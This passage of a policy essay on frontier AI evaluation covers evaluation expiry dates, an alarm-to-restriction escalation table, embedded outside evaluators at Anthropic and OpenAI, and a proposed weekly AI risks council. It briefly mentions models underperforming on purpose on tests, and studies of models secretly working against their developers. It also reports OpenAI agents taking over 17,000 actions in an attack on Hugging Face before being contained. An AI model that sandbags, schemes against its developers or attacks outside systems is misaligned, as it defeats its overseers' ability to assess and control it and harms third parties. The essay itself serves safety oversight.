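For a released model with fixed weights, only elicitation improves. In the retesting example above, it added a factor of 1.6 a year, or a doubling about every 18 months. At that rate the 5-hour result would stay valid for 32 months, but a single new scaffold could use up the whole margin much sooner, so a cap of perhaps six months would be wise. Further training, new tools, a much better public scaffold or theft of the weights should invalidate the result at once.

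The deadline will have little effect unless missing it has consequences. One option is for the developer to restrict the model to a small group of staff until a new round of evaluations is complete. This would give the developer a reason to meet the deadline.

Engineers use a broader version of this idea called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) uses methods from self-driving cars to keep such arguments up to date. It links claims in the argument to measurements, so that when a measurement goes outside its limits, the developer knows which claims to review. An expiry date prompts the developer to review claims that weaken with time.

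### From alarm to restriction

The Frontier Model Forum describes how some developers use quick comparisons during training as leading indicators of a jump in ability. Some have begun to build dashboards that show these results in real time, although this is not yet established practice. An unexpectedly low score may also justify more testing, since the test could be faulty or the model could be underperforming on purpose.

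A developer could connect these tests to decisions as follows. The two-week figure for a full round comes from the forum's estimate for a model near a threshold, and the other times are illustrative.

| Step | What starts it | Who has authority | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light test | A new checkpoint, or a new week for a released model | Assessment team | 1 day |
| Alarm | A score outside limits set in advance | Evaluator on duty, who can stop wider access to the model | 1 day |
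| Targeted retest | An alarm that the evaluator can't explain | Head of assessment | 5 days |
| Full round | A retest that leaves at least a 5% chance of a dangerous new ability, or an expiry date | Head of assessment | 14 days |
| Restrictions | A finding that the model has reached the threshold, or that evaluators can't rule it out | A named senior executive | 2 days |

The whole sequence takes at most 23 days. If training continued throughout and ability doubled every four months, ability would grow by about 14% in that time. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 25 days from announcing a pause to announcing its finding, so 23 days is demanding but realistic.

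The evaluator on duty needs the power to stop wider access without asking the team training the model. Dismissing an alarm should require a written reason and a second signature. That rule would at least have made another person look at OpenAI's security alert of June 2026.

Some of this division of authority already exists. According to the forum, most developers of the most capable models keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models. Developers may also separate the testers from the people who make the final decision. The decision-maker typically has the power to stop training or a release and takes formal responsibility for any remaining risk. If testers confirm a worrying ability, the developer may tighten security for the rest of the training run and add safeguards before its own staff use the model.

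Developers sometimes write down their methods and scoring rules before a test, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The forum cautions that flaws in new tests often show up only while the tests are running, so a rigid plan can backfire. A good compromise would be to allow changes but record each one and the reason for it.

This still leaves a conflict of interest. The forum expects the decision-maker to balance competing priorities within the organisation, and one of those priorities will usually be releasing the model.

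### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could reduce that conflict if they can see what happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to do embedded evaluation itself. But the model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model, which supports the argument.

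In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside evaluation.

Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

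METR is a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work and that SecureBio was also an evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, but these can still matter a great deal, as they did in METR's November report on Anthropic.

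OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

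The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge.

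Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not keep the promise. He quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions, which is useful because they will at least know that something is missing.

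The pilot may reveal few new abilities. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and none of the four assessors is mainly looking for dangerous capabilities. METR may still find some, because it can sample checkpoints from the training run.

Even with access, evaluators may not be able to get through all the evidence. When they investigated the Hugging Face attack, the evaluators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A developer that wants an independent check within 23 days will need evaluators who already know its systems before a warning occurs.

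Outside assessments can also be scheduled independently of model releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed several companies, each of which shared its most capable internal models and private information about their use and monitoring. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, which would help with models that stay inside a company for months. However, the companies approved what METR could disclose.

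### A weekly council

A single developer can't see the warning signs at its competitors. In August 2026 Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed that the federal government pool these signs through a weekly AI risks council. Her plan, described in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), would have technical leaders from the AI companies meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of foreign models.

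Each week the council would ask which plausible explanation of the signs was the most dangerous, and what to do now if it were true. It would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in knowledge and the steps to take. The assessment would go to one White House official with the power to order more government tests, convene an emergency response or alert the president. Easterly argues that none of this requires a new agency or law.

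The proposal addresses a real weakness, since a standing weekly meeting might have led OpenAI and Hugging Face to compare their evidence sooner in July. But asking for the most dangerous explanation every week could produce many false alarms, which is why the evidence against each scenario is so important. The council would still depend on what companies chose to bring to it.

President Trump's AI task force, a group of advisers, has taken up a small part of this work. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November its members discussed progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, and how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Incident reports would give a council information only after an incident, whereas Easterly's official could order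 a test beforehand.

### False alarms, costs and surprises

Staff who see too many false alarms will stop taking alarms seriously, and the targeted retest is mainly there to prevent this. In 1,000 uses, the light test in the earlier false-alarm example would raise 20 true alarms and 45 false ones. If a retest confirms 80% of the true alarms and only 10% of the false ones, about 20 cases go on to a full round, and nearly four-fifths of them are real.

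However, the retest wrongly clears four models that are over the threshold, and the light test had already missed 80 of the 100 such models. Full evaluation rounds on fixed expiry dates are therefore necessary even if the alarms work as planned.

Cost is a reasonable objection to running full rounds on everything. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that fully simulating an attack may not be feasible for every model, and suggests running full simulations periodically and applying the results to similar models. Developers can also exempt models trained with little computation, unless they are specialised, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. Delay may cost a large developer more than the tests do, but in the example above, the retest would end about two-thirds of alarms within a week of the light test.

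A list of indicators can't include a danger that nobody has imagined. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list this among the critical limitations of warning about loss of control, and no method removes it. Broad measures such as perplexity help a little. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and using it requires no theory about how the model might cause harm. The forum notes that a sharp departure from past patterns can be informative even though nobody can reliably say what it means for real-world ability. Evaluators can use such a departure to decide when to look, then spend part of each round letting specialists try the model on problems of their own choosing.

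Some failures will be too fast for any of these steps. OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, according to Oman Observer, and a five-day retest can't stop an attack that takes hours. Withdrawing the model quickly doesn't solve this either, because it mainly helps with risks that grow gradually. Isolated test systems and automatic limits on what a model can reach have to be in place before the attack starts. Where an ability could cause severe harm in less than 23 days, the developer should apply the restrictions when the alarm sounds and lift them only if the full round clears the model.
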